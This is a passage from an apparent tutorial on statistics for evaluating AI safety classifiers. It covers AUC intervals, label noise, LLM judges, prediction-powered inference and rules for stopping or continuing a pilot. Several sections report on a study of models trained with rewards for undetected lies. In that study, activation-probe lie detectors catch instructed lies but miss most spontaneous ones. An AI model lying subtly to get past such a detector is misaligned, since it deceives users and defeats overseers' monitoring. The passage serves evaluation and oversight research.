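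The result was almost unbiased in Varma and Simon's simulations, whether or not the data contained a real signal. It estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, which may differ between rounds.

Choosing among prompts for a language model is easier because it involves no training. Once the team has scored all 100 items with each of 20 prompts, it can choose the best prompt on 80 items and record that prompt's AUC on the other 20 items. It can then repeat this with a different 20 items held out each time, until every item has been held out once, without making any more model calls.

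Here is what each method costs for a pilot of 50 harmful and 50 harmless items, not counting the final classifier that the team trains on all of them:

| Method | Classifiers to train | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single 50/50 split | 1 | Standard error of 0.056, and only 50 items for training |
| Five-fold, averaged | 5 | Training on 80 items, no exact interval |
| Leave-one-out, pooled | 100 | AUC can be far too low |
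| Leave-pair-out | 2,500 | No ROC curve, no established interval |
| Tournament leave-pair-out | 4,950 | No established interval |
| Nested five-fold, 20 layers | 505 | Tests the procedure, not one fixed classifier |

Training a linear probe on stored activations takes so little compute that even 4,950 repetitions may be practical. For a guard model that takes hours to fine-tune, only the options in the first two rows are realistic.

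### When to keep a test set untouched

Cross-validation works only if a program can repeat every step of the development. If someone reads the classifier's mistakes on the pilot items and rewrites the prompt to fix them, no program can redo that work separately for each group. A valid test then requires either new items or pilot items set aside before the rewriting starts.

An untouched test set is also better for evaluating one finished classifier. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a particular trained classifier, because cross-validation measures the average performance of classifiers trained in the same way. A team that needs a valid interval for the probe it will deploy, or error rates at a chosen threshold, should test that probe at that threshold on items not used to build it.

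Setting aside half of a pilot for testing widens the confidence interval, however. For an observed AUC of 0.85, the logit interval from 25 harmful and 25 harmless items runs from 0.71 to 0.93, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for the full set. The estimate from the split may also be no closer to the truth. With 20 equally good variants whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's AUC on all 100 items has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.049, compared with 0.056 for an unbiased test on 50 items. With independent errors, the winner's typical error is 0.076 and the split is clearly better. When errors are correlated, the split still has the advantage that its errors go in both directions and its interval has roughly the stated coverage.

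It is better to develop the classifier on other data and keep all 100 pilot items for testing. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on about 200 simple factual statements, which are much easier to collect than realistic examples of deception. For comparison, they also trained probes on 80% of each deception dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%. These probes had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, but such a split leaves only about 11 test items in the smallest dataset. Even if a probe perfectly separated five deceptive items from six honest ones, the one-sided lower bound on its AUC would be only 0.55.

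## Wrong labels and unrepresentative items

A confidence interval accounts for only sampling error. If some labels are wrong, or the items differ from those the classifier will receive in use, adding more items of the same kind narrows the interval around the wrong value. Suppose faulty labels make a classifier with a true AUC of 0.85 score 0.78 on average. With 50 items per class, an observed AUC of 0.78 has a logit interval of 0.68 to 0.86, which includes the true value. With 500 items per class, the interval is 0.75 to 0.81, which excludes it.

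### Random labelling errors

Let a be the share of items labelled harmful that are really harmless, and b the share of items labelled harmless that are really harmful. Assume for now that these errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores. The AUC compares one item labelled harmful with one labelled harmless, so there are four kinds of pair:

| Item labelled harmful | Item labelled harmless | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
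|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | Really harmless | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Really harmless | Really harmless | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Really harmful | Really harmful | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Really harmless | Really harmful | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

Observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

If 10% of each class is mislabelled, a true AUC of 0.85 appears as 0.78 (0.81 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.15). *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) calls this kind of mixture a mutual contamination model, and *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent formula to analyse training on mislabelled data.

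Only the sum of a and b matters:

| a + b | True AUC 0.85 | True AUC 0.95 | True AUC 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Better classifiers lose more. With 10% of each class mislabelled, even a perfect classifier would have an expected AUC of only 0.90.

The shares a and b can be much larger than the labeller's error rate. Suppose 10% of the traffic is harmful, and a labeller gets 10% of harmful items and 10% of harmless items wrong. Out of 1,000 items, the labeller correctly marks 90 as harmful but also marks 90 of the 900 harmless items as harmful. Half of the items labelled harmful are then harmless, and a classifier with a true AUC of 0.85 scores about 0.67 against these labels.

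As long as a + b is below 1, random errors do not change which of two classifiers has the higher expected AUC, because the formula is a straight line that slopes upwards. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with the related 2015 result that optimizing the AUC on corrupted labels gives the same classifier as optimizing it on clean ones. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that developers can do this without estimating the error rates.

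Wrong labels do, however, shrink the measured gap between the classifiers. With 10% of each class mislabelled, true AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 appear as 0.78 and 0.82. If the two estimates still have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 480 items per class instead of 203.

A team that knows a and b can reverse the formula to estimate the true AUC. If 10% of each class is mislabelled, an observed AUC of 0.85 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.94. But if a team rechecks 20 items from one class and finds two errors, the interval for that class's error share is 3% to 30%, which is too wide for a useful correction. A pilot of 100 items is small enough for a second person to relabel completely, and relabelling also catches errors that aren't random.

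### Errors shared by the labeller and the classifier

In the six-item example from the first section, the classifier misranked only one pair, scoring the harmful item C at 0.38 and the harmless item x at 0.55. Suppose C is a politely worded harmful request and x is a harmless question full of alarming words. A labeller who judges by the wording will label C harmless and x harmful. The AUC then rises from 8/9 to 1, because the labels now contain the same mistakes as the scores.

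Labelling errors can inflate AUC substantially when they match the classifier's own errors. In the extreme case, the labeller mislabels the 10% of harmful items that the classifier scores lowest and the 10% of harmless items that it scores highest. If the scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, a true AUC of 0.85 then appears as 0.96. The same number of random errors would lower it to 0.78. A team that knows only that 10% of its labels are wrong therefore cannot tell whether its measured AUC is too high or too low.

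Such errors might arise from the prompt given to a judge model. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label responses as truthful or deceptive. They tried an older and a newer prompt on 200 responses from a model whose training had rewarded undetected lies. GPT-4o labelled 57.5% of the responses deceptive with the older prompt and 74% with the newer one. A person who could not see either label agreed with the newer prompt's label on 28 of the 33 responses where the two differed.

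Many of the lies that the older instructions missed were omissions or understatements. The study's lie detector, an activation probe, also misses subtle lies of this kind. Under the older labels, some of the detector's misses would therefore count as truthful responses that it had correctly passed. The person checked only the cases where the two sets of instructions led to different labels, so any mistakes common to both sets would remain.

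### High agreement with an LLM judge

Teams that use a language model as a judge usually compare its labels with human labels on a small sample and, if agreement is high, treat its remaining labels as if people had written them. Arawjo tested this practice by simulating groups of outputs with no real difference in quality and judges with built-in biases, such as a preference for longer responses. Ordinary significance tests at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of such comparisons.

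On five-point rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". This held for most of the agreement measures, and the rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For yes/no labels, which are closer to what a safety pilot uses, better agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

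This is probably because random errors by the judge lower its agreement with people and also make differences between groups harder to detect. A judge with few random errors and a small, consistent preference for one group will agree well with people, and a test on its scores will easily detect that preference. Simulated judges without a bias produced false positives at the expected rate of 5%, so the 37% depends on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate. A real judge might do better or worse.

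Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real student essays on four topics. The average score from six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which counts as substantial agreement. A test on the judges' scores found a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). The judges had rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low on a five-point scale, and 860 essays were enough for these errors to produce a significant result.

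When a team compares two safety classifiers, a judge built on the same language model as one of them may make the same mistakes as that classifier and count them as correct answers.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge labels with a smaller number of human ones. Suppose a classifier has flagged 1,000 items in live traffic and the team wants to know its precision, the share of these items that are harmful.

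1. The judge labels all 1,000 items and calls 300 of them harmful, or 30%.
2. The team picks 100 of the items at random, and people label them.
3. Among these 100 items, the judge called 32 harmful and people called 26 harmful, so the judge's figure is 6 percentage points too high.
4. The team subtracts this from the judge's overall figure, which gives a precision of 24%.
5. The standard error allows for uncertainty in both the overall figure and the correction. If people and the judge disagreed on 10 of the 100 items, it is about 3.2 points, compared with 4.4 points from the 100 human labels alone.

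The judge can be biased without biasing the result, because the method uses the human labels to measure and correct the judge's bias. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable.

The items people label must be a random selection. In the example, people overruled the judge on 8 of the 32 items it had labelled harmful. If the team had asked them to check only the items the judge labelled harmful, it would have concluded that the judge's estimate was 25 points too high and reported a precision of 5% instead of 24%. Labelling only the items where two judges disagree causes a similar problem. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the items later used for the correction, for the same reason that a team should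 not tune a classifier on its test items.

The benefit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With n human labels and N items in all:

Effective number of human labels = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

For 30 human labels, 300 items and ρ² = 0.4, this gives an effective sample size of about 47, so using the judge is equivalent to adding 17 human labels. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 items, the effective sample size averaged 1.57 times the number of human labels at ρ² = 0.4 and about 2.3 times at ρ² = 0.6. Arawjo considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

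With very few human labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone. Arawjo's evalstats software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each group being compared. If the judge agrees with every human label in a small sample, the correction treats it as infallible. But a judge that makes no errors on 30 items could still have a true error rate as high as 9.5%, by the zero-count bound used earlier for false alarms.

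*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to detection rates, false-alarm rates and the AUC. A detection rate is the share of all items that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the share that are harmful. Both shares are averages that human labels can correct. The AUC is harder because each item's contribution depends on the other items. According to Arawjo, the paper does not construct hypothesis tests, so a team comparing two classifiers would need additional methods. The theory also assumes a large sample, so a team with 30 human labels should first check the intervals by simulation.

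Arawjo's software includes a corrected Mann-Whitney test, which is based on the same count of pairs as the AUC. The test assumes that the team knows each item's group and that the judge's errors are in the scores. A classifier evaluation has a different problem, because the scores are exact and the judge makes its errors in assigning items to groups.

This correction is unnecessary if people can label all 100 items in the pilot. It becomes useful when a team wants to extend its test to thousands of items and can afford human labels for only a fraction of them.

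### Easy items and mixed groups

Even with perfect labels, the AUC depends on which harmless items the team includes. Suppose 25 of the 50 harmless items are ordinary requests, such as recipes, and the other 25 are borderline, such as questions about storing chemicals safely. If the classifier has an AUC of 0.99 against the ordinary items and 0.71 against the borderline ones, the overall AUC is the average, 0.85. With 40 ordinary items and 10 borderline ones it would be 0.93, and with 10 ordinary and 40 borderline it would be 0.77, which are the two ends of the rough confidence interval.

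The right mix of easy and hard items depends on what the team wants to measure. If nearly all live traffic is easy, a representative test set should be mostly easy too. But a team that wants to know whether the classifier can distinguish dangerous chemistry questions from safe ones needs the AUC on the hard items alone.

Discarding unclear cases also makes a test easier, though the classifier will still encounter them in use. If five of the 50 harmful items are ambiguous and the classifier ranks them no better than chance, dropping them raises the AUC from 0.85 to 0.89.

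If a language model writes the harmful prompts and the harmless ones come from a log of real users, a classifier can score well by recognizing the style. It can also score well by recognizing the topic. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful items and 10 of the 50 harmless ones are about chemistry, and the rest are general conversation. A classifier that gives chemistry a high score but cannot detect harm would have an AUC of 0.5 within each topic. Its AUC over all the items would be 0.80, because 64% of the pairs compare a harmful chemistry item with a harmless conversation. Writing a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each harmful item prevents this.

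### A lie detector that misses spontaneous lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a lie detector could help in preference learning, where labellers choose between pairs of responses and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A linear probe on the model's activations scores each response. Flagged responses go to a careful, expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one, simulated to usually prefer an undetected lie to the truth. The resulting preferences train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. They used Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion.

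The main dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 scenarios in which an AI assistant has sensitive information and a user asks a question about it. Each scenario comes with a truthful and a deceptive response. The researchers also made a version in which the model under study wrote both responses. Since models seldom lie without a reason, the researchers usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." A smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged which responses were deceptive.

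The detector's AUC was 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. An appendix separates the lies that the models told on instruction from those they told spontaneously:

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for all lies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Deceptive responses in the test set | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Of these, spontaneous | 271 | 122 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

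Spontaneous lies were too rare to lower the AUC much. A detector that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful response, and ranked spontaneous lies at random, would have an AUC of 0.95 on the 8B model's mix of lies and 0.98 on the 70B model's. If half of the lies were spontaneous, its AUC would be 0.75.

The problem arose even though the sample was large enough. If there were as many truthful responses as deceptive ones, the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.94 would extend less than 0.01 on either side. The low detection rates are also well established, since the Wilson interval for the 8B model's 9% rate is about 6% to 13%.

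Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each lie with the truthful response from the same scenario. For instructed lies, the detector scored the lie higher in 90 to 100% of pairs. For spontaneous lies, detectors trained on the model's own responses did so in 61% and 72% of pairs, and detectors trained on the original DolusChat responses did so in 54% and 53%.

They do not think this is strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response does. In one example, both responses admit that explosives passed through a checkpoint, and their scores are within 0.01 of each other. GPT-4o-mini may also have mislabelled some truthful responses as lies, but random errors would have to be very common to explain the results. If 30% of the spontaneous lies were really truthful, the 72% would correspond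 to 81% for the real lies, and the 53% to only 54%. A team that cares about unprompted deception should therefore not rely on the AUC of 0.98, whatever the exact share of wrong labels.

The source of the responses also mattered. Detectors trained and tested on the original DolusChat responses, which are short and mostly come from other models, had AUCs above 0.98 at every model size. But at the highest detection targets, such a detector flagged more than half of the truthful responses that the 8B model had written itself. A pilot that takes its test items from the same source as the training data would miss this problem.

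### Subgroups in a pilot of 100 items

A pilot with 50 deceptive responses in the same mix as the 70B test set would contain about two spontaneous lies on average, and 12% of such pilots would contain none. Even planned subgroups are small. The table is for a team that divides its 50 harmful items equally among categories of harm and a classifier that catches 80% of the items in each category. The last column compares the harmful items in one category with all 50 harmless items, for a true AUC of 0.85.

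| Categories | Harmful items in each | 95% interval for the detection rate | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 67 to 89% | 0.039 |
| 2 | 25 | 61 to 91% | 0.052 |
| 5 | 10 | 49 to 94% | 0.079 |
| 10 | 5 | 38 to 96% | 0.111 |

If a pilot has ten categories of five items each, catching all five items in a category gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 55% for the detection rate in that category. The lowest of the ten observed rates will often look alarming by chance, so a team should treat it as a reason to collect more items in that category.

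Statistical methods can use data from other categories to improve the estimate for a small one. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) estimates a language model's accuracy on individual topics within larger question sets. The plain average for a small topic varies widely, while a prediction based on other topics may be biased. The paper's estimator combines the two for each topic, and on several datasets it was more accurate than either alone.

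This kind of method is less suitable for finding blind spots. When a category has only two items, the method has to rely mostly on its prediction from the other categories. If the classifier does well on instructed lies but fails on spontaneous ones, the combined estimate for spontaneous lies will probably be far too high.

A team that already suspects a weakness can instead include more items that test it. With 25 spontaneous lies and 50 truthful responses, a detector that ranked them at random would get an AUC between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of pilots, which is precise enough to show that an overall AUC of 0.98 does not apply to spontaneous lies.

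## Deciding whether to run a larger evaluation

Most of the work in a larger evaluation is usually finding and labelling items. A team that wants to compare its classifier with a slightly better one may need about 200 items per class instead of 50. If each harmful item is an example of deception that takes an expert an afternoon to write, the extra 150 will take that expert 30 weeks, working every weekday afternoon.

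The team could spend those 30 weeks on a classifier that is too weak to use, or drop one that would have been worth having. To weigh these risks, the team needs to decide how good a classifier must be, and it should do so before seeing the pilot's AUC.

The smallest useful AUC depends on the classifier's intended job. Suppose the team wants a first filter and can send 20% of harmless items to a second check. If scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, the filter catches 64% of harmful items at an AUC of 0.80, 73% at 0.85 and 83% at 0.90. A team that needs to catch nearly three quarters would set its smallest useful AUC at 0.85. If it could send only 5% of harmless items to the second check, the same AUC would catch 43%, and the team would need a higher minimum.

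### Go, amend and stop criteria in clinical trials

Clinical researchers have worked on this problem for longer than AI evaluators, because a full trial can take years. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) extended a widely used reporting standard for randomised trials to cover pilots. They say that a pilot should test whether the full trial is feasible, not whether the treatment works. They also say that researchers should choose the pilot's size to suit its feasibility questions and report any criteria they set in advance for going ahead with the full trial.

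For a safety classifier, the feasibility questions are whether the team can find enough harmful items, how long each one takes to label, how often two labellers agree, and how many items the classifier fails to score.

*Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) recommends three possible decisions after a pilot instead of two: go, amend and stop. "Amend" is for problems that the researchers can fix. In a trial of obesity surgery called By-Band-Sleeve, more patients than expected were eligible (74% against a target of 60%), but fewer than expected agreed to have their treatment assigned at random. The researchers lowered their recruitment forecast and went ahead.

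A team can also use the middle outcome, "amend", as an excuse to continue. A trial of exercise "boosters" in Sheffield missed its target of collecting follow-up data from 75% of participants, and missed other criteria too. It proceeded with changes, then closed early because of poor recruitment and missing data. A team that chooses "amend" should therefore state what went wrong and how it will fix it, and test the fix before paying for the full evaluation.

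*Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose the cutoffs and the sample size together. The researcher sets an unacceptable rate and a higher, acceptable rate, then collects enough data to reject the unacceptable rate when the acceptable one is true. If those rates are 50% and 75%, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power requires about 34 observations.

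Suppose a team writes candidate harmful prompts and a second person checks whether each is really harmful. The team would stop if that person confirmed 65% or fewer, and go ahead at 85% or more. According to the tables by Lewis and colleagues, this takes 42 candidates, and the result is significantly above 65% if the second person confirms at least 33:

| Confirmed out of 42 | Decision |
|---|---|
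| 0 to 27 | Stop |
| 28 to 32 | Make major changes |
| 33 to 35 | Make minor changes |
| 36 to 42 | Go |

A process whose true rate is exactly 85%, the threshold for a clear "go", gets that result in only about half of pilots, because its observed rate is as likely to fall below 85% as above it. It gets "minor changes" in about 40% of pilots and a worse result in 10%.

When a pilot has several criteria, Lewis and colleagues base the overall decision on the worst result. They calculate that three independent criteria with 90% power each have a combined power of 73%, which is the chance of avoiding the two worst outcomes on all three. If all three true rates were exactly at their "go" cutoffs, the chance of three clear "go" results would be only about one in eight. A team should therefore set each "go" cutoff somewhat below the rate it expects.

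Eldridge and colleagues warn that a pilot can miss a strict threshold by chance, and they advise treating thresholds as guidelines in many cases. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* gives the same advice and asks researchers to justify each threshold, though the justification need not be statistical.

### Can a pilot also judge performance?

The case against using a pilot to judge a treatment is that its estimate is too noisy. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, a guidance page from a research centre of the US National Institutes of Health, lists a preliminary test of the research hypothesis among the most common misuses of pilots. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, argues that such a test can lead researchers to go ahead or to stop too readily. He cites simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which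 researchers ran the full trial whenever the pilot's estimate exceeded the smallest important effect, 0.25 standard deviations:

| True effect | Pilots that led to a full trial |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 19% |
| 0.20 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 81% |
| 0.80 | 97% |

The 43% error rate is the highest but probably the least serious, because an effect of 0.20 is nearly large enough to matter. It is more serious that 19% of useless treatments went forward and 19% of good ones did not.

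Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, accept that pilots lack power but think they can still provide preliminary evidence. They point out that a false positive in a full trial gives patients a treatment that doesn't work, while one in a pilot mainly wastes the funder's money on a full trial. They therefore suggest using narrower confidence intervals than usual, such as 75% or 85%, and comparing them with the smallest important difference.

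In the running example, the logit interval is 0.76 to 0.91 at 95% confidence, 0.78 to 0.90 at 85%, and 0.80 to 0.89 at 75%. All three come from the same data, and the 85% and 75% intervals are narrower only because they have a higher risk of error. That risk may be reasonable when the only consequence is a larger test.

Lee and colleagues' example also shows the danger of relying on a pilot result. They used the first 40 patients in a leg ulcer trial as a pilot. After three months, patients treated in clinics scored 12.8 points higher on a general health scale than those treated at home, and the 75% interval lay at or above the smallest important difference of 5 points. In the full trial, the difference at 12 months was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 10.8. Chance may have inflated the early result, or the benefit may have faded between three and twelve months.

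A pilot can also help rule out effects large enough to justify a larger study. *Sample size calculations for pilot randomized trials* (2013) proposes a one-sided 80% confidence limit for the effect, and calculates that the pilot needs at least 9% as many participants as the main trial. If a pilot of that size shows no effect, the upper limit equals the effect the main trial is designed to detect. But a useless treatment will show an effect above zero half the time, so a pilot this small stops only half of useless treatments. It also stops 20% of treatments that have the full effect.

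A pilot with 50 items per class does better. Suppose the team wants a new classifier to improve the AUC by 0.05, from 0.85 to 0.90, and the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The full comparison needs about 203 items per class, roughly four times as many as the pilot. If the team stops whenever the one-sided upper 80% confidence limit on the improvement is below 0.05, it will drop about 70% of new classifiers that are no better and 20% of those that achieve the full improvement.

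The clinical advice therefore applies well to comparisons between two classifiers, which, like clinical trials, have small effects and a lot of noise. It is too strict for estimating a single classifier's AUC. With 50 items per class in a pilot, researchers would almost never mistake a classifier with a true AUC of 0.70 for one with 0.85, so ignoring the result would waste the labels.

### A rule for the AUC

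Suppose the team goes ahead if the observed AUC is at least 0.85. Using the Hanley-McNeil standard errors, classifiers of different quality would pass this often:

| True AUC | 50 items per class | 25 items per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 21% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 94% | 86% |

No sample size can improve the middle row. The pilot in the example passed with exactly 0.85, so it would have failed if one harmful item had ranked lower.

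A middle zone deals with such cases by asking for more items. The team can go ahead if the lower one-sided 80% limit for the AUC is above 0.85, and stop if the upper one is below it. With 50 items per class, this means going ahead at an observed AUC of about 0.88 or more and stopping below about 0.82:

| True AUC | Stop | Add items | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 0.85 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
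| 0.90 | 1% | 26% | 73% |

The running example falls in the middle zone. Suppose the team then adds 50 items per class and runs the larger evaluation if the AUC over all 200 items is at least 0.85. Over both stages, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 passes about 7% of the time, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 is rejected about 2% of the time. Testing 200 items from the start would lower these error rates to 6% and 1%, but the staged rule needs only about 130 items on average for these two classifiers.

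The best cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 100 pilots were split evenly between classifiers with a true AUC of 0.80 and classifiers with a true AUC of 0.90, a cutoff of 0.85 would produce 6.5 wrong "go" decisions and 3 wrong "stop" decisions on average, while a cutoff of 0.82 would produce about 16 and 0.3. If both mistakes are equally bad, 0.85 is better. If losing a good classifier is ten times as bad as running one unnecessary evaluation, 0.82 is better because it roughly halves the total harm. Lee and colleagues similarly observe that a drug company may accept more wrong "go" decisions for the first drug of its kind than for one of several. In the same way, a team with twenty other probes to try can accept a higher risk of dropping a good one.

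All these cutoffs assume correct labels. If 10% of the items in each class have the wrong label and the errors are random, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 scores 0.82 on average, and the team will stop about half the time.

### Planning from the pilot's result

The effect observed in a pilot is a risky basis for calculating the size of the next study. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006) predicts that researchers who rely on it are likely to abandon studies worth doing and to run others with too little power.

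Halving the expected gap between two classifiers quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. A team whose pilot underestimates the gap therefore concludes that a larger evaluation would need too many items and gives up, while a team whose pilot overestimates it runs a study that is too small. In *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, Albers and Lakens (2018) call the distortion from following up only on pilots that make the larger study look feasible "follow-up bias", and examine how it depends on the largest sample researchers are willing to collect. They also find that η², a common measure of effect size, biases the sample size calculation, and advise against using it.

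In the earlier example of an improvement from 0.85 to 0.90, the gap observed in a pilot with 50 items per class has a standard error of 0.036. Suppose 100 teams each run such a pilot, plan a follow-up with 80% power to detect the gap they observed, and give up if the follow-up would need more than 400 items per class.

1. About 34 teams give up, because they observed a gap below 0.036 or a gap in the wrong direction.
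2. The other 66 run a follow-up, but many of them observed a gap that was too large. Their average power is about 58%.
3. About 38 teams end up with a significant result.

If all 100 teams had instead planned for a gap of 0.05, each would have tested 203 items per class, and about 80 would have detected the improvement.

This happens even though no team required a statistically significant pilot result. Published effects have usually passed that filter too. Simonsohn (2013) explains in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* that researchers who plan a replication around a published effect will usually assume too large an effect.

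The best alternative is to plan for the smallest effect worth finding. Sim distinguishes this effect, which is a matter of judgement, from the effect a study may find. A team that would switch classifiers for an improvement of 0.05 should plan for 0.05 whether its pilot showed 0.02 or 0.10. The protocol for *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth* applies this principle when deciding whether to run a full trial, but not when choosing its size. It calls a full trial probably unjustifiable if the upper 80% limit falls below a useful effect set in advance, but uses the pilot's estimate to calculate the full trial's sample size.

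Some quantities, such as the correlation between the two classifiers' AUC estimates, have to come from data, and the team can plan with a cautious value for these. If the pilot estimate of the correlation is 0.8, the comparison needs 86 items per class. Planning for 0.7 raises this to about 126, a modest increase that protects against an optimistic estimate. Using a cautious limit for the gap itself requires far more items. If the pilot gap is 0.05, the lower 80% limit is about 0.02, and detecting a gap that small takes about 1,300 items per class.

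Another approach is to average the power over all the gaps that remain plausible after the pilot. Lee and colleagues describe this average, which statisticians call assurance. Suppose the pilot shows a gap of 0.05 and the team has no other evidence. The plausible gaps then follow a normal distribution centred on 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.036:

| Items per class in the follow-up | Power if the gap is 0.05 | Average power |
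|---|---|---|
| 203 | 80% | 65% |
| 406 | 98% | 75% |
| 720 | over 99% | 80% |

No follow-up could raise the average above 92%, because there is an 8% chance that the new classifier is no better. The average is a more realistic estimate of the team's chance of success than the usual figure, but it depends on what the team believed before the pilot. Lee and colleagues caution that different prior beliefs can lead to different conclusions when the pilot is small.

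The decision may depend on the budget. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists resource constraints among six ways to justify a sample size, alongside power and accuracy. A team that can afford only 60 more items should work out what it could learn from them, and skip the evaluation if no likely result would change its decision.

The team must also decide whether to count the pilot items towards the final result. Clinical researchers include data from an internal pilot in the main analysis and exclude data from an external pilot. Including the pilot items biases the result slightly upward, because the team only continues after a good pilot. If the true AUC and the cutoff for continuing are both 0.85, the pilots that pass have an average AUC of 0.88. After the team adds 150 new items per class, the combined AUC averages about 0.858, which is above the true value by less than half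 of the combined AUC's standard error. Including the pilot items is reasonable if the classifier, the labelling instructions and the source of the items have not changed. Avery and colleagues advise an external pilot when researchers expect substantial changes.

### Adding items in stages

A team that adds items gradually and stops when the answer seems clear is more likely to get a false positive, because each test of the data is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. If two classifiers are equally good, testing for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate to 14%, and testing after each of ten raises it to 19%.

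Group-sequential tests solve this by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter significance level at each. With two equally spaced looks, the Pocock rule requires p below 0.029 each time, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. To detect the improvement from 0.85 to 0.90 with 80% power, a team would plan for up to 226 items per class and take its first look after 113. If the improvement is real, the team has about a 46% chance of stopping at the first look, so it uses about 173 items per class on average, compared with 203 for a single test. If there is no improvement, the team will almost always need all 226.

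Eldridge and colleagues say that because pilots are small, they rarely have rules for stopping early, but give one example in which the researchers could stop after 60 patients if p was 0.02 or less. The researchers used an alpha-spending function, which divides the 5% false-positive rate among the interim and final analyses according to how much of the data has been collected by each one.

Some teams want to check their results after every item. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that every interval in the series contains the true value. A team that uses one can stop at any point, for any reason, and still have a valid interval.

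*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), on testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple version for averages of numbers between 0 and 1. It spends a little of the 5% error at each sample size n, in shares that shrink with n² and add up to 5%. The resulting interval is the observed average plus or minus:

Half-width = √[ln(65.8 × n²) ÷ (2n)]

For 45 detections out of 50, this gives a detection rate between 55% and 100%, compared with 79% to 96% for Wilson's interval. Even with 1,000 items, this version's half-width is 9.5 percentage points. It is too wide to be much use in a pilot, though more elaborate versions are narrower.

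A test designed for one question can be much quicker. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes tests based on e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a team wants to show that a classifier catches more than 60% of harmful items, and hopes the true rate is 90%:

1. The team starts with a score of 1.
2. For each harmful item that the classifier catches, it multiplies the score by 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5.
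3. For each one the classifier misses, it multiplies the score by 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 0.25.
4. It stops and claims success if the score reaches 20.

If the true detection rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it *ever* reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. Eight catches in a row are enough to claim success, as are 11 catches and one miss. A classifier with a true detection rate of 90% needs about 14 items on average to reach 20.

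The speed comes from betting that the true rate is 90%. If it is actually 75%, the score tends to shrink slowly, and about four times in ten it will never reach 20, no matter how many items the team tests.

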